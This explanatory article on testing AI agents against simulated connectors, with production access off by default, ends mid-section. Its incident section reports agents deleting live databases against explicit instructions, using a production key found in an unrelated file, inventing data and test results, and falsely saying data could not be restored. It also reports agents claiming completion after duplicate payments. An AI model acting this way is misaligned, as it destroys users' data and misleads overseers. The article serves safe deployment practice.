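# Testing AI agents on simulated systems first, with production connectors off by default

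## Agents, connectors and the meaning of "simulation first"

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling outside software and reading the results. That software may be a shop's order database, a payment service, a hospital's patient record system or a factory's control system. A connector is the software link, with its credentials, that carries the agent's requests to one such system. "Simulation first" means that developers run a new agent against simulated connectors, which accept the same requests in the same format but touch no real system, before giving it access to live ones. Live connectors reach production, the systems and data on which real people or equipment depend, and they stay off until someone with authority turns them on.

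Engineers assembled this practice from existing pieces of software testing, the safety evaluation of AI models and the rules of certain industries. It did not originate in a single paper or standard, and "simulation first" is a label of convenience.

### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it treats some of that text as instructions to other software. The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal.

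The loop starts when a developer gives the model a task and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its arguments. The model then writes either a final answer for the user or a tool call, as Bolin (2026) explains for OpenAI's coding agent Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A tool call is a structured request such as "refund order 1042". The surrounding program passes the call to the connector, which does the work, and the program then adds the result to the end of the conversation. The model runs again with that result included, and the loop repeats until the model writes a final answer. Bolin mentions that a single turn could involve hundreds of calls.

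The model never carries out an action itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that Claude receives only the description of a tool and the result of the call, never the code that runs in between. A developer can therefore replace that code without changing what the model reads about the tool. Whether "refund order 1042" moves any money depends on which system the connector reaches.

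### Reads, writes and what can be undone

For example, a refund agent for an online shop might have three tools: one to look up an order, one to issue a refund and one to email the customer. Looking up an order is a read, because it fetches information without changing anything. Issuing a refund and emailing the customer are writes, because each has a side effect, which is a lasting change outside the conversation.

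Some writes are easy to reverse and others are impossible to reverse, but whether the software has an undo button is a poor way to tell them apart. In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) class a write as destructive if it deletes data, reaches other people or moves money. Sending an email counts because the recipient has now read it, even though the mailbox itself only gains a message. On their list, "get order" is a read, and both "refund" and "send email" are destructive. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats email the same way but uses a different test, which is whether the software running the agent can restore the earlier state without outside help.

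The refund is the debatable case, because a shop that has refunded the wrong person can ask for the money back. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable, hard to recover and irreversible. An action is compensable if a known further step can make up for it at a bounded cost, and hard to recover if recovery needs a human or an outside process. A refund that only the customer's goodwill can reverse seems closer to hard to recover. Under the paper's standard, exact restoration requires that somebody recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent already has the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

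Even a good backup can fail this standard. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file, had a second writer change it afterwards, and then restored the saved copy. In every trial with a later edit, this brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. Waghmare and Sufi also labelled 536 tools that agents use in practice, and classed 115 of the 203 that change anything as irreversible. Those labels are drafts, and when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched. The reviewer chose the more severe class in 67 of the 73 mismatches, so the drafts don't appear to overstate severity.

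Whether a call is safe to repeat also matters, particularly when money is involved. Moving a calendar event to Friday twice has the same result as moving it once, but sending an email twice leaves the customer with two emails, and a refund connector with no guard against duplicates may pay out twice. Kovalenko and Redchych cite an experiment by Li (2026) in which leading agents repeated the write in 56 to 74% of cases where the first attempt was still in progress or the request had arrived twice.

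Tool makers can attach labels for some of this. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard through which many agents reach their tools, has labels for whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive and whether it is safe to repeat. By default, an unlabelled tool is assumed to make destructive changes and to be unsafe to repeat. The labels are only hints, and Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server can declare a tool read-only and still delete the user's files.

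This matters largely because developers can only partly rewind an agent after a mistake. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates what an agent knows from what it has changed. Developers can always roll back what the agent knows by cutting text from the conversation, but they can roll back only some of its actions. If the agent has emailed a customer, cutting the last few lines leaves the model with no trace of the email, but the customer still has it.

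### One refund, handled twice

Suppose a customer writes that the lamp in order 1042 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The developer runs the refund agent on this message first with simulated connectors and later with live ones.

| Tool call from the model | With simulated connectors | With live connectors |
|---|---|---|
| Look up order 1042 | Returns an invented order from a test table: one lamp, $40, delivered | Returns the customer's order from the shop's database: one lamp, $40, delivered |
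| Refund $40 on order 1042 | Marks the invented order as refunded and returns a refund number | Has the payment provider send $40 to the customer's card and returns a refund number |
| Email the customer | Saves the message to a log and returns "sent" | Delivers the message to the customer's inbox and returns "sent" |

Both runs use the same model, instructions, list of tools and program that runs the loop, but the developer starts the agent with simulated connectors in the first and production connectors in the second. The first run only produces a log for the shop to read, while the second costs the shop $40 and sends a customer an email.

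The simulated connectors in the table must keep track of what has happened. If the agent looks up order 1042 again after the refund, the invented record must show the refund. Otherwise the agent will have false information and may well pay again. In *Why AI Agents Need Simulated Environments*, Maoz (2026) gives the example of a booking agent. After the agent moves a reservation to March 15, the simulated connector must show that date as taken. Maoz runs WireMock, which sells simulation tools, but the argument does not depend on using its tools.

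In *AgentOrch*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the same arrangement on a larger scale. They took 650 procedures from business software and gave the agents tools for services such as Slack, Salesforce and Google Sheets. Each tool had a real connector and a simulated one, with the same format for arguments and results. They ran each original procedure through the real connectors, recorded what it did, and judged the models against that record. The language models used only the simulated connectors, because live services would have been slow and changed between runs, and the models' mistakes would have sent real messages and altered real records.

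The simulated and production runs can differ in content even when their formats are identical. An invented customer may look invented, and the agent may behave differently as a result.

### Why the practice needs both halves

The practice has two rules. Teams test agents on simulated connectors first, and they keep live connectors off by default, so nobody can use one unless a person with authority has explicitly enabled it. A missing or faulty configuration file leaves the connector off. A team could adopt either rule without the other, and many ordinary setups follow only one.

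An agent can use any tool within its reach, so a simulated connector protects only the system it replaces. Suppose a shop simulates its payment connector but has no rule about the others, and its email connector still works. If the shop tests the agent on copies of two hundred real orders, the agent can pass the test and still email two hundred customers that a refund is on its way. Codex's sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain the agent's actions, has a similar limit. Bolin notes that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user adds through the Model Context Protocol fall outside it and need their own guardrails. A developer who knows only that "the agent runs in a sandbox" could easily miss this.

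Suppose a shop keeps every live connector off and simulates nothing. Its agent is safe but can't do any work. Eventually a manager will want refunds to go out, and whoever enables the connector will have no record of how the agent handles a partial refund or a customer who lies about the lamp, so the agent will first be tested on real customers. Keeping the connector off delayed the risk but didn't reduce it, because nobody learned anything in the meantime. If the shop had run simulations, the person asked to enable the connector would have a reason to read the logs first, and could refuse if the agent had done badly.

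### What comes from software testing, and what agents change

Programmers had the same problem long before language models, because they had to test code that charges credit cards without charging real ones. The usual solution is a test double, named after the stunt double who replaces an actor in a dangerous scene. Meszaros, in *xUnit Test Patterns*, describes it as a "test-specific equivalent" of the component it replaces. It doesn't have to behave exactly like the original. According to O'Reilly's *Test Double*, it only has to offer the same interface, so that the code under test can call it in the same way.

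*Test Doubles*, a chapter by Trenk and Bly in a book on software engineering at Google, works through a payment example that is close to the refund agent. The payment code receives its link to the credit card service from outside at the start instead of creating its own, a technique called dependency injection. In production it receives the real service, and in a test it receives a few lines of code that always report a successful charge. Trenk and Bly are wary of such stand-ins, however. Google's engineers overused them for years and ended up with tests that took constant upkeep and rarely found bugs. They now prefer the real component where it is fast and predictable, and want larger tests on real components to back up the small ones.

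Software teams also keep staging environments, which are working copies of a whole system where they rehearse a change before release. Payment companies have built simulation into their own products. Stripe's *API keys* describes two separate sets of keys. Requests made with a test key return simulated customers, payments and refunds, and no card network processes anything, while the same requests made with a live key move money. A program can't use one type of key to access objects that belong to the other. Stripe advises developers to keep keys out of their code and let the server supply them, so that going live means supplying a different key and working through a checklist. Stripe now also lets developers mark a key as belonging to an AI agent, and by default a human reviewer must then approve the agent's refunds.

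The refund agent's developer can therefore use nearly all of the same methods, including stand-ins with matching interfaces, connectors passed in from outside, and separate keys. But the agent does not have a known set of paths, as Trenk and Bly's payment code does. That code checks whether the card has expired and charges it if it has not, so a tester can list every path and try each one.

An agent chooses each call after it sees the result of the last one. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses this to distinguish agents from workflows, in which programmers fix the path in advance, and recommends agents for tasks where nobody can predict the number of steps. It also warns that an agent's errors can compound, and advises extensive testing in sandboxes. With three tools and a limit of ten calls, the refund agent has 88,572 possible sequences of tool names (3 + 9 + 27 + … + 3¹⁰), not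 counting differences in refund amounts or email wording. Most of these sequences will never occur, but a tester cannot know beforehand which ones will. One successful run is not enough to show that the agent is reliable. Maoz points out that the same model with the same prompt and tools can make four correct calls in one run and add a needless fifth in the next, and recommends hundreds of runs.

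The model can restore the list by writing out its entire plan as a fixed workflow before anything runs, so that a reviewer can read it. Liu and colleagues compared this approach with agents that worked step by step, scoring each run on whether it followed the prescribed procedure and produced the right side effects. The step-by-step agents scored higher with every model, by about 41 percentage points for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, and 8.5 for Claude Opus 5 Thinking. Part of that advantage may have arisen because they also saw the details of the particular case, which the advance planners did not. A shop that wants to read the plan in advance still gives up some accuracy, though far less than it would have a few years ago.

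## Why agents are tried on simulated systems first

Agents are tried on simulated systems first mainly because a test on live systems can cause the accident that the testers want to rule out. An agent needs hundreds of test runs, and a shop that did them on its live systems, with real orders and an employee watching, would take that risk each time. Live tests are also slow, expensive and hard to repeat, and they seldom include the rare faults that testers most need to see.

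### Damage during the test

Suppose a refund agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a serious mistake on each run, such as refunding every open order instead of one. The chance that it completes 1,000 runs without a serious mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A shop that tests this agent 1,000 times on live systems therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one serious accident.

A shorter live test is safer, but the shop learns less from it. With 100 live runs, the chance of an accident falls to about 10%, so an agent with this fault would pass nine times in ten. The shop needs about 3,000 runs without a serious mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the rate is one in 1,000, a live test of that length has a 95% chance of causing an accident and will cause three on average. In simulation, the same 3,000 runs would produce about three mistakes, which would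 only be recorded in a log.

The calculation assumes that runs are independent and equally risky, but real mistakes tend to cluster. An agent that misreads one kind of order will probably misread all orders of that kind, so a test may produce no accidents or a dozen. Clustering raises the chance of a clean test above 37%, but the average is still one accident per 1,000 runs. The one-in-1,000 rate is only an illustration. At one in 100,000, 1,000 live runs would carry a 1% risk of an accident, and the argument for simulation would depend on how bad the accident could be.

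An employee watching the test can stop a mistake only if it happens slowly. At the software company PocketOS, whose case appears below, the deletion took nine seconds. Professional testers have had trouble too. Some of Anthropic's own evaluations of Claude had unintended effects on real websites.

### Repeatable runs, lower costs and faults on demand

A live test changes the system it runs on. If an agent refunds order 1042 in one run, for example, the next run starts with an order that no longer needs a refund. With simulated connectors, the developer can reset the simulated shop after every run.

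Being able to repeat a test from the same data is most useful for comparing two versions of an agent. If the old version handled Monday's customers and the new one handled Tuesday's, any difference in their results may come from the customers. In simulation, both versions can face the same 500 complaints, starting from the same data. The model's choices still vary between runs, so the developer has to repeat each complaint several times, but the shop's starting data stays the same. Liu and colleagues kept live services out of their comparison of models partly for this reason.

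Live runs also cost money when the agent does everything right. A thousand correct refunds of $40 come to $40,000, and a thousand emails go out with them. Outside services also usually limit how many requests one account may send. If the payment provider allows 60 requests a minute and each run needs six, 1,000 runs take at least 100 minutes and use up allowance that the shop's real customers need. A simulated connector has no such limit unless the developer adds one, but the shop still pays for every call to the language model.

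Simulation helps most with rare faults. Suppose that in one payment out of 10,000 the money moves but the confirmation gets lost, and that the agent responds by paying again half the time. A double payment then occurs in one run out of 20,000, so 1,000 live runs have only a 5% chance of revealing the problem. With a simulated payment connector, a developer can drop the confirmation in every run, and ten runs then have a 99.9% chance of showing at least one double payment. But the simulation only measures how the agent responds to a lost confirmation. The developer needs live records to learn how often confirmations get lost.

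### Four reported incidents

The following cases all became public as stories about agents with write access to live systems. How the agent got that access varies considerably, and one case may not have involved an agent.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was building a web app with a coding agent from Replit. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database, then apologized* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, a period when nobody should change anything. According to the newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs, the database held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, and the agent had received eleven instructions to leave production alone. The agent reportedly also produced fake data and invented test results, according to the *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public register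 of AI failures. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database, but posts reproduced by LatestLY show that he did.

No account identifies a particular password or key, but the agent could reach the production database from its development environment. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this "unacceptable" in a post that NDTV reproduced, and wrote that Replit had begun to separate development and production databases automatically. Disabling the production connector would have prevented the loss, and an agent can still write an app using invented contacts. Lemkin's only safeguard was a written instruction, which a model can fail to follow.

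PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage their bookings. In April 2026, its founder had the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, do a routine task in the staging environment. The agent ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

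Both companies involved say the key that let the agent do this was on the user's machine. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the statement by the founder, Crane, says the agent searched for a key and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that key to add and remove web domains, and did not know that it could also delete volumes. The provider's statement, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that the key gave access to everything in the account. Secondhand accounts disagree about how the agent got access. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, for instance, wrote that the developer had given the model access to production, which is not how either company describes it.

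The two statements conflict on who was responsible for such a powerful key. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to limit what a key could do. Abdelwahab lists narrower types of key, including one for a single project, but admits that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion request sent directly by a program took effect at once.

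The damage was smaller than it first looked. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and helped the firms rebuild newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Crane published this account before the outcome was clear. Abdelwahab reports that Railway later recovered all the data, and Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says this happened two days after the deletion.

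Switching off connectors in the agent's list of tools would not have prevented this, because the agent sent the request from the command line with a key it had found. PocketOS was already following part of the practice by having the agent work in staging. An "off by default" rule would have helped only if it also kept any key that worked on production off the agent's machine. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its reasons is weak evidence of why it acted, but a setup without such a key would not have relied on the agent guessing correctly.

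In July 2026, a developer reworking some pages of a personal website connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the site's live database, hosted by Supabase. The fullest account is Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, a Russian news report whose title quotes the agent's message to the developer: "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The developer had allowed the agent to run commands and to fix problems with the database's structure by itself.

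The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages the structure of databases. One Prisma command compares two versions of a structure using a "shadow" database, a disposable one that it empties and rebuilds. The agent gave the address of the production database as the shadow. Prisma then wiped all 22 tables, including users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. Two tables were not rebuilt, because the outdated files that Prisma used for the rebuild did not include them. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, which took unplanned work on the whole site.

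A disabled connector would have prevented the loss, and so would a read-only credential, because emptying a table is a write. Human approval of each command might not have been enough, because "migrate diff" sounds like a harmless comparison and a reviewer would have had to notice the wrong address in one of its settings.

In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing unnamed sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The production company, Mastiff, had supposedly let the agent onto its server. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) relayed the claim that many hundreds of days of work had disappeared. The broadcaster, TV4, at first confirmed only a "technical breakdown" and told the newspaper that it knew nothing about AI being involved.

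*No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 then investigated and concluded that a person had deleted the show and that no AI was involved. A backup had also failed. The raw footage survives, so editors can cut the season again, but TV4 has moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* notes that nobody has reported what the agent's job on the server was, and no account describes its credentials either.

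If the unnamed sources are right, keeping the agent away from the finished edit would have saved the edit. By TV4's account, disabling the connector would have made no difference, but a working backup would have solved the problem. TV4 is not neutral, but a named executive supports its account and nobody has publicly supported the other. On present evidence, the case should not be listed as an agent failure, although several international outlets reported it as one.

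### What incident reports leave out

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by a data security company, lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without any attacker. These cases can't be used to calculate how often agents do serious damage, because nobody publishes the total number of runs. The rate would be about one in 5,300 if the cases came from a million runs, but about one in 5.3 million if they came from a billion. The count of accidents is uncertain too. Dramatic failures spread quickly online, while a company that deletes its own data may prefer to keep quiet, and a security company has a commercial reason to find many cases.

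The individual reports often depend on one person's word. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, based on a Reddit post that no longer exists. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) relies on the developer's Reddit post and two blogs for the Opus 5 case. One blog dates the event to early August, although Antipov had already covered it on 30 July.

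Errors also persist in later summaries. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that mentions "significant data loss" but omits the recovery. Mallett describes the recovery correctly but wrongly identifies Anthropic as the operator of Cursor.

The reports are more useful for showing how an accident can happen than how often. One agent ignored a written instruction, another found a forgotten key, and a third put a production address where a disposable one belonged. A developer can check for each of these problems without knowing how common it is.

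### The case against simulating first

Simulated connectors take time to build and to update whenever the real service changes. For a small team, this work may take longer than building the agent did.

As a rough guide, a simulation is worth building when it costs less than the expected damage from live testing, which is the number of planned test runs times the chance of a serious accident per run times the cost of one accident. With 1,000 runs, a one-in-1,000 risk and $50,000 per accident, the expected damage is $50,000, enough to pay for a few months of an engineer's time. With a risk of one in 100,000, it is $500, or roughly one day's work. This calculation understates the benefit of simulation because it leaves out the rare faults that only a simulation would have exposed before launch. Even so, it is probably reasonable for someone with a hobby website and good backups to skip an elaborate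 simulation.

A simulated system often doesn't need to be elaborate. Payment companies such as Stripe supply test keys, and an empty database costs little. In the Opus 5 case, the Prisma command had a setting for a disposable database, and a blank one would have been enough.

Delaying an agent's launch also does harm. If a shop spends six weeks on simulation, its staff handle refunds by hand for six more weeks and its customers wait longer. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody writes an incident report about a late refund. It makes sense to match the length of testing to the damage the agent could do. An agent that only drafts replies for an employee to send needs much less testing than one that moves money, and a shop can turn on order lookups while refunds are still off.

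The risk of false confidence is harder to answer. A simulation contains only the problems its developers thought of. To catch the PocketOS accident, a simulation would have needed a forgotten production key in an unrelated file. Developers who knew about such a key would have removed it from the real machine instead of copying it into a test. According to Crane, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible" and that "We have evals for this", meaning tests of how agents behave.

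Failures in simulation deserve more weight than passes. An agent that makes a payment twice in simulation will probably do the same in live use, so a failure is a good reason to keep the connector off. A pass is much weaker evidence, because even three thousand clean runs only support a claim about the conditions in those runs. This is why the practice also restricts live connectors, rather than opening all of them after a good test result. But a manager with a deadline may well treat a good result as permission to open them all, when a team that had never run a simulation might have been more careful. The incident reports don't show how often that happens.

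### Starting with read-only live access

A team could skip simulation and start by giving the agent read-only access to live data. Antipov recommends read-only access by default, along with separate test databases and human approval for commands that delete data.

This option takes little work to set up, and the agent sees the shop's actual records, including misspelled names, half-cancelled orders and other details the developers would not have thought to invent. It would also have prevented the Opus 5 accident, and the Replit one if the limit had applied to the database itself. It would not have protected PocketOS, where the agent obtained a second credential with more permissions than its task required.

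The read-only limit has to be part of the credential, so that the database rejects any attempt to write. A setting in the agent's own software is less dependable. Cursor's "Plan Mode", for example, is supposed to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which an agent deleted files despite explicit instructions to stop. A Cursor employee then acknowledged "a critical bug" in how the mode enforced its limits.

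Read-only access also leaves some risks. The agent sees real customers' names and addresses, and can pass them on if it has any way to send messages. Its requests still count towards rate limits and can slow a busy database. The data changes from day to day, so a developer can't repeat a run exactly.

The largest drawback of read-only access is that the test ends before the agent takes any action that could do harm. A refund agent with read-only access can look up order 1042 and state that it would refund $40, but the developer doesn't learn what it would do if the refund failed, or if the payment went through and the confirmation got lost. This hardly matters for an agent that only answers questions about deliveries, which may never need more than read-only access.

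A team can combine live lookups with simulated refunds, but then the live record of an order never shows the refund. If the agent checks the record and issues the refund again, the team will record a mistake that the test setup caused. To avoid this, the team has to store the simulated changes separately and add them to every live record before the agent reads it.

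## How simulated connectors are built

Developers have five main ways to produce a simulated connector's replies. They can write fixed replies, replay replies recorded from the real service, code a small imitation of the service, have a language model generate replies, or run a copy of the real software on synthetic data. A team can mix these, using one for payments and another for email.

A quick way to compare the designs is to have the agent refund order 1042 and then look it up again. In the live shop, the order now shows a refund.

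| Design | What the developer supplies | What the lookup after the refund returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed canned replies | One reply per tool | No refund, however often the agent pays |
| Replay of recorded traffic | Logs of earlier real calls | A refund, if the recorded run made the same calls in the same order |
| Hand-coded backend | Starting data and rules | A refund |
| Language model | Tool descriptions and the conversation so far | Probably a refund, but nothing guarantees it |
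| Copy of the real software | The software and synthetic data | A refund, after the same delay as in the live shop |

### Fixed canned replies

The simplest way to simulate a connector is stubbing, in which the developer writes one fixed reply for each tool. For example, "look up order" always returns an order for a $40 lamp, marked as delivered, and "refund" always returns a success message. A stub takes minutes to set up, runs instantly and is good enough for a narrow test, such as whether the agent puts the order number in the right field.

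Stripe's stripe-mock is a more polished version. It checks requests against the published specification of Stripe's real service, rejects unknown parameters and copies some valid values into its reply, so a charge comes back with the amount the program asked for. But it stores no data, and it returns a success message even when a developer wants to test a particular error. Stripe planned in 2017 to make the replies realistic, later dropped the idea, and now recommends the tool only for "basic sanity checks".

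A stub's lack of memory matters more for agents than for ordinary code. Suppose two agents each refund order 1042, and one of them then looks up the order to check. The stub's canned reply still shows no refund, so that agent concludes that the payment failed and issues a second refund. The other agent passes because it never checks, so the test ranks the worse agent higher. Trenk and Bly describe the same limit for ordinary tests, which can't save an item to a stub and then read it back.

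### Replaying recorded traffic

Replay uses recorded traffic to simulate a connector. A recorder stores each request to the real service and its reply, and during a test the simulated connector finds the matching request and returns the stored reply. These replies keep the oddities of real data, including the service's strange error messages. The main drawback is the work of collecting the traffic, since somebody has to make the real calls first and then remove passwords and customers' details.

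*Chronicle* (2026) presents an agent recorder that removes secrets before it stores anything. A developer can run some steps live and take the rest from the recording. For example, if the refund agent once paid the wrong customer, the shop can rerun that incident with a new model and the recorded tool replies. This works as long as each step's output depends only on its recorded input. The paper names steps that read a clock or a database as exceptions.

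An order lookup reads a database, so it is one of the exceptions. The correct answer to "look up order 1042" changes after the refund. Chronicle numbers repeated calls so that it can return their recorded responses in order. But suppose the old agent looked up the order, issued the refund and looked up the order again, while the new agent does both lookups before issuing the refund. The new agent's second lookup then shows a refund that hasn't happened yet, and the agent may reasonably decide there is nothing left to do.

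The new agent may also make a call that the recording doesn't contain. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that a developer needs an explicit rule for such calls. Stopping the run avoids making up a response, but it discards the runs in which the new agent behaved differently, which are often the ones the developer wanted to see. If an agent has a 90% chance of matching the recording at each step, this rule discards about 65% of ten-step runs. Replay is therefore better suited to regression tests, where a developer changes one thing and expects most of the run to stay the same, than to tests of a new agent.

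### A hand-coded backend that keeps state

A hand-coded backend is a small program that imitates the service. The developer supplies starting data, such as order 1042 for a $40 lamp, and writes rules for handling requests. For example, a refund can't exceed the price, a refund changes the order's status, and an unknown order number returns "not found". The program works out each reply from the current data, so looking up the order after a refund shows its new status.

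AgentOrch, the business-software benchmark described earlier, uses a backend of this type for its 64 tools. Liu and colleagues copied the real connectors' tool names and formats and reproduced the error behaviour that their procedures needed. Each run of the 3,220 test cases starts with its own fresh state, and later calls in a run can read what earlier calls changed.

They also measured how closely the simulated connectors matched the real ones. They replayed tool calls recorded on the real connectors through the simulated ones, one at a time and without any model making decisions. The side effects matched the real record in 99.32% of runs. On the benchmark's overall score, which also counts whether the calls ran in the right order and without unexpected errors, agreement was 98.54%.

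These figures are high, but they cover only the calls that correct procedures make. A confused agent makes other calls, such as a refund for a negative amount or for an order it has already deleted. The replay check provides little evidence about how the simulation handles those calls, although finding an agent's mistakes is the main reason to simulate. Trenk and Bly advise that a stand-in should stop with an error when it receives a request it doesn't support, so that the developer learns of the gap instead of reading a made-up result.

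The main drawback of this design is the engineering time it takes. Besides the rules, every test case needs starting data that makes sense. In AgentOrch, only about 38.5% of the generated test cases passed the first round of checks, and the team had to regenerate and recheck the rest. Trenk and Bly want the team that owns a real service to write and maintain its simulated version, since that team knows when the service changes.

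A small shop can sometimes use an existing simulator instead of building one. PaperTiger is a free imitation of Stripe that stores customers and payments, gives each test its own environment, and lets a developer move its clock forward. The shop could use the clock to see what the agent does when a customer asks for a refund the day after a 30-day returns period ends.

A poorly simulated connector can cause failures that look like the agent's fault. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools written in code with the real ones, using identical data in both so that missing records would not count as logic errors. The simplest version scored 53.3% on F1, a measure that combines false alarms and misses. It often rejected valid but complicated requests because of restrictions the real tools don't have, and it gave generic error messages where the real server gives specific codes. An agent that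 can use those codes to recover from an error would not have that information in the simulation.

### A refund whose confirmation gets lost

A backend with state can also simulate faults, such as the lost confirmation described earlier. In that case, it records the $40 refund and then returns a timeout. A good agent looks up the order, sees the refund and doesn't issue another.

The developer should pair this test with a second one in which the agent receives the same timeout but the backend has recorded no refund, so the agent needs to try again. An agent that never retries would pass the test for double payments but leave some customers without their money.

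Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a set of such pairs into a benchmark called LIMBO, with six simulated services and twelve kinds of fault. LIMBO scores the agent from a ledger of everything the services carried out, not from the agent's reports. This matters because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

When the write had gone through and only the reply was lost, six leading models repeated the write in 0.5% of runs, because they nearly always checked first. Two weaker models repeated it in 18%. The 56% and 74% rates mentioned earlier come from the same models on harder faults, which a lookup can't resolve. If the refund is still in progress, the lookup doesn't show it, so the agent pays again and the original payment arrives afterwards. Many agents tried waiting, but all 123 that waited at least a minute before repeating the request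 still caused a duplicate.

A better connector mostly solves the problem of duplicate writes, which a better model doesn't. Some payment services accept an idempotency key, a unique label on a request that lets the service detect and ignore repeats. When Li added keys to every write that needed one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. A shop that copies its provider's interface therefore has to include these keys if the provider supports them and leave them out if it doesn't. In LIMBO's own billing service, a repeated refund is harmless but a repeated charge goes through twice, so even two payment tools from one company may need different rules.

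A second lookup should show the refund only after the same delay as in the real service. Real services often update their search pages or account lists with a delay. In LIMBO's runs where a reply was lost and the agent checked before trying again, duplicates occurred in 13.4% when the information lagged and 0.8% when it was current. If the live order page takes two minutes to show a refund, a simulated page that shows it at once will make the agent look safer than it is.

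The wording of the test instructions also affects the results. LIMBO's tasks end with a request to do everything exactly once. Without that sentence, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a lookup can resolve. A developer who adds such a reminder to the test instructions, but not to the live ones, will underestimate the risk of duplicates.

Faults can also hit the program that runs the agent. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) injected crashes and other faults into such a program, using stored model responses so that only the software around the model varied. In 200 pairs of crash and replay, the version with all its safeguards repeated no actions, while each of the simpler versions repeated 117. Xu then switched off reconciliation, the step that checks the target system to determine what happened before the crash. The program still repeated no actions, but in all 100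 cases where the action had gone through, it no longer had a way to determine that. In a shop, no refund would be issued twice, but an employee would have to check by hand whether each refund interrupted by a crash had gone through.

### Replies written by a language model

A language model can simulate the service instead. It receives the tool's description, the agent's call and the conversation so far, and writes a plausible reply. The developer doesn't need to write code for each new tool, so this is the quickest way to simulate a hundred tools. It costs more to run, because a second model has to generate a reply to every tool call. For 3,000 test runs with ten calls each, that is 30,000 replies.

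ToolEmu was an early simulator of this type. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox*, with 144 test tasks and another model to grade how dangerous the agent's actions were. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures it found would also be failures in the real world. Roughly three in ten were therefore false positives, which is tolerable when looking for problems but too many when measuring how often they occur.

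Later researchers used such simulators to produce training data. In *SafeAgent*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to generate risky situations and simulate the tools in them. Training four open models on safe responses raised the share of test scenarios they handled safely by about 45 percentage points. GPT-4o also graded the actions, and the same method generated the test scenarios, so some of the gain may come from learning to match GPT-4o's grading. The reported improvement on real-world tasks was smaller, at 28.91%.

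More recent work tests the simulators themselves and finds them unreliable for tools that change a system's state. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models the complete current state of a system, a tool call and the tool's code. Each model had to predict the reply and the new state, which the researchers compared with the result of running the code. The models got the state right at least 99% of the time when nothing needed to change, but only 10 to 23% of the time when something did. The range was 36 to 72% with one change, and no model exceeded 4% with five.

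A refund can change five things: the order's status, the amount refunded, the time, the list of refunds and the shop's balance. The reply is much easier to get right than the state. For four of the models, in cases with at least three changes and a wrong state, the reply was still exactly right 50 to 64% of the time. In such a case, the agent would read that the $40 refund had succeeded and have no sign that the simulated order was now wrong.

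The percentages may be too low for current models. One wrong field counted as failure, and some fields, such as clock times, can't be predicted without running the code. The models also ran without extended reasoning, and stronger ones have come out since. But the models were given the tool's code. Teams mostly need model-written replies when they don't have the code, since otherwise they could run it, and the model must then guess the rules as well as apply them.

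One remedy is to keep the state outside the model that writes the replies. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), one model updates a written record after each call, and the simulated tools' replies are based on that record. Only 1.33% of tool results were invented, or 3.61% when a weaker model kept the record. Reviewers checked 50 updates by hand and found 92% correct. That is far better than the EnvSimBench results, although human reviewers can accept updates that an exact comparison would reject. But errors build up over a long run. If each update has an independent 92% chance of being correct, ten consecutive updates will all be correct only about 43% of the time.

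### OpenAI's test of realism

OpenAI ran the largest test of model-written tools. It wanted to have a new model continue old conversations to forecast how often the model would misbehave. This is difficult with coding agents because their tool calls read or change files and outside services. OpenAI could not rebuild all the services, and using the live ones would have been unsafe.

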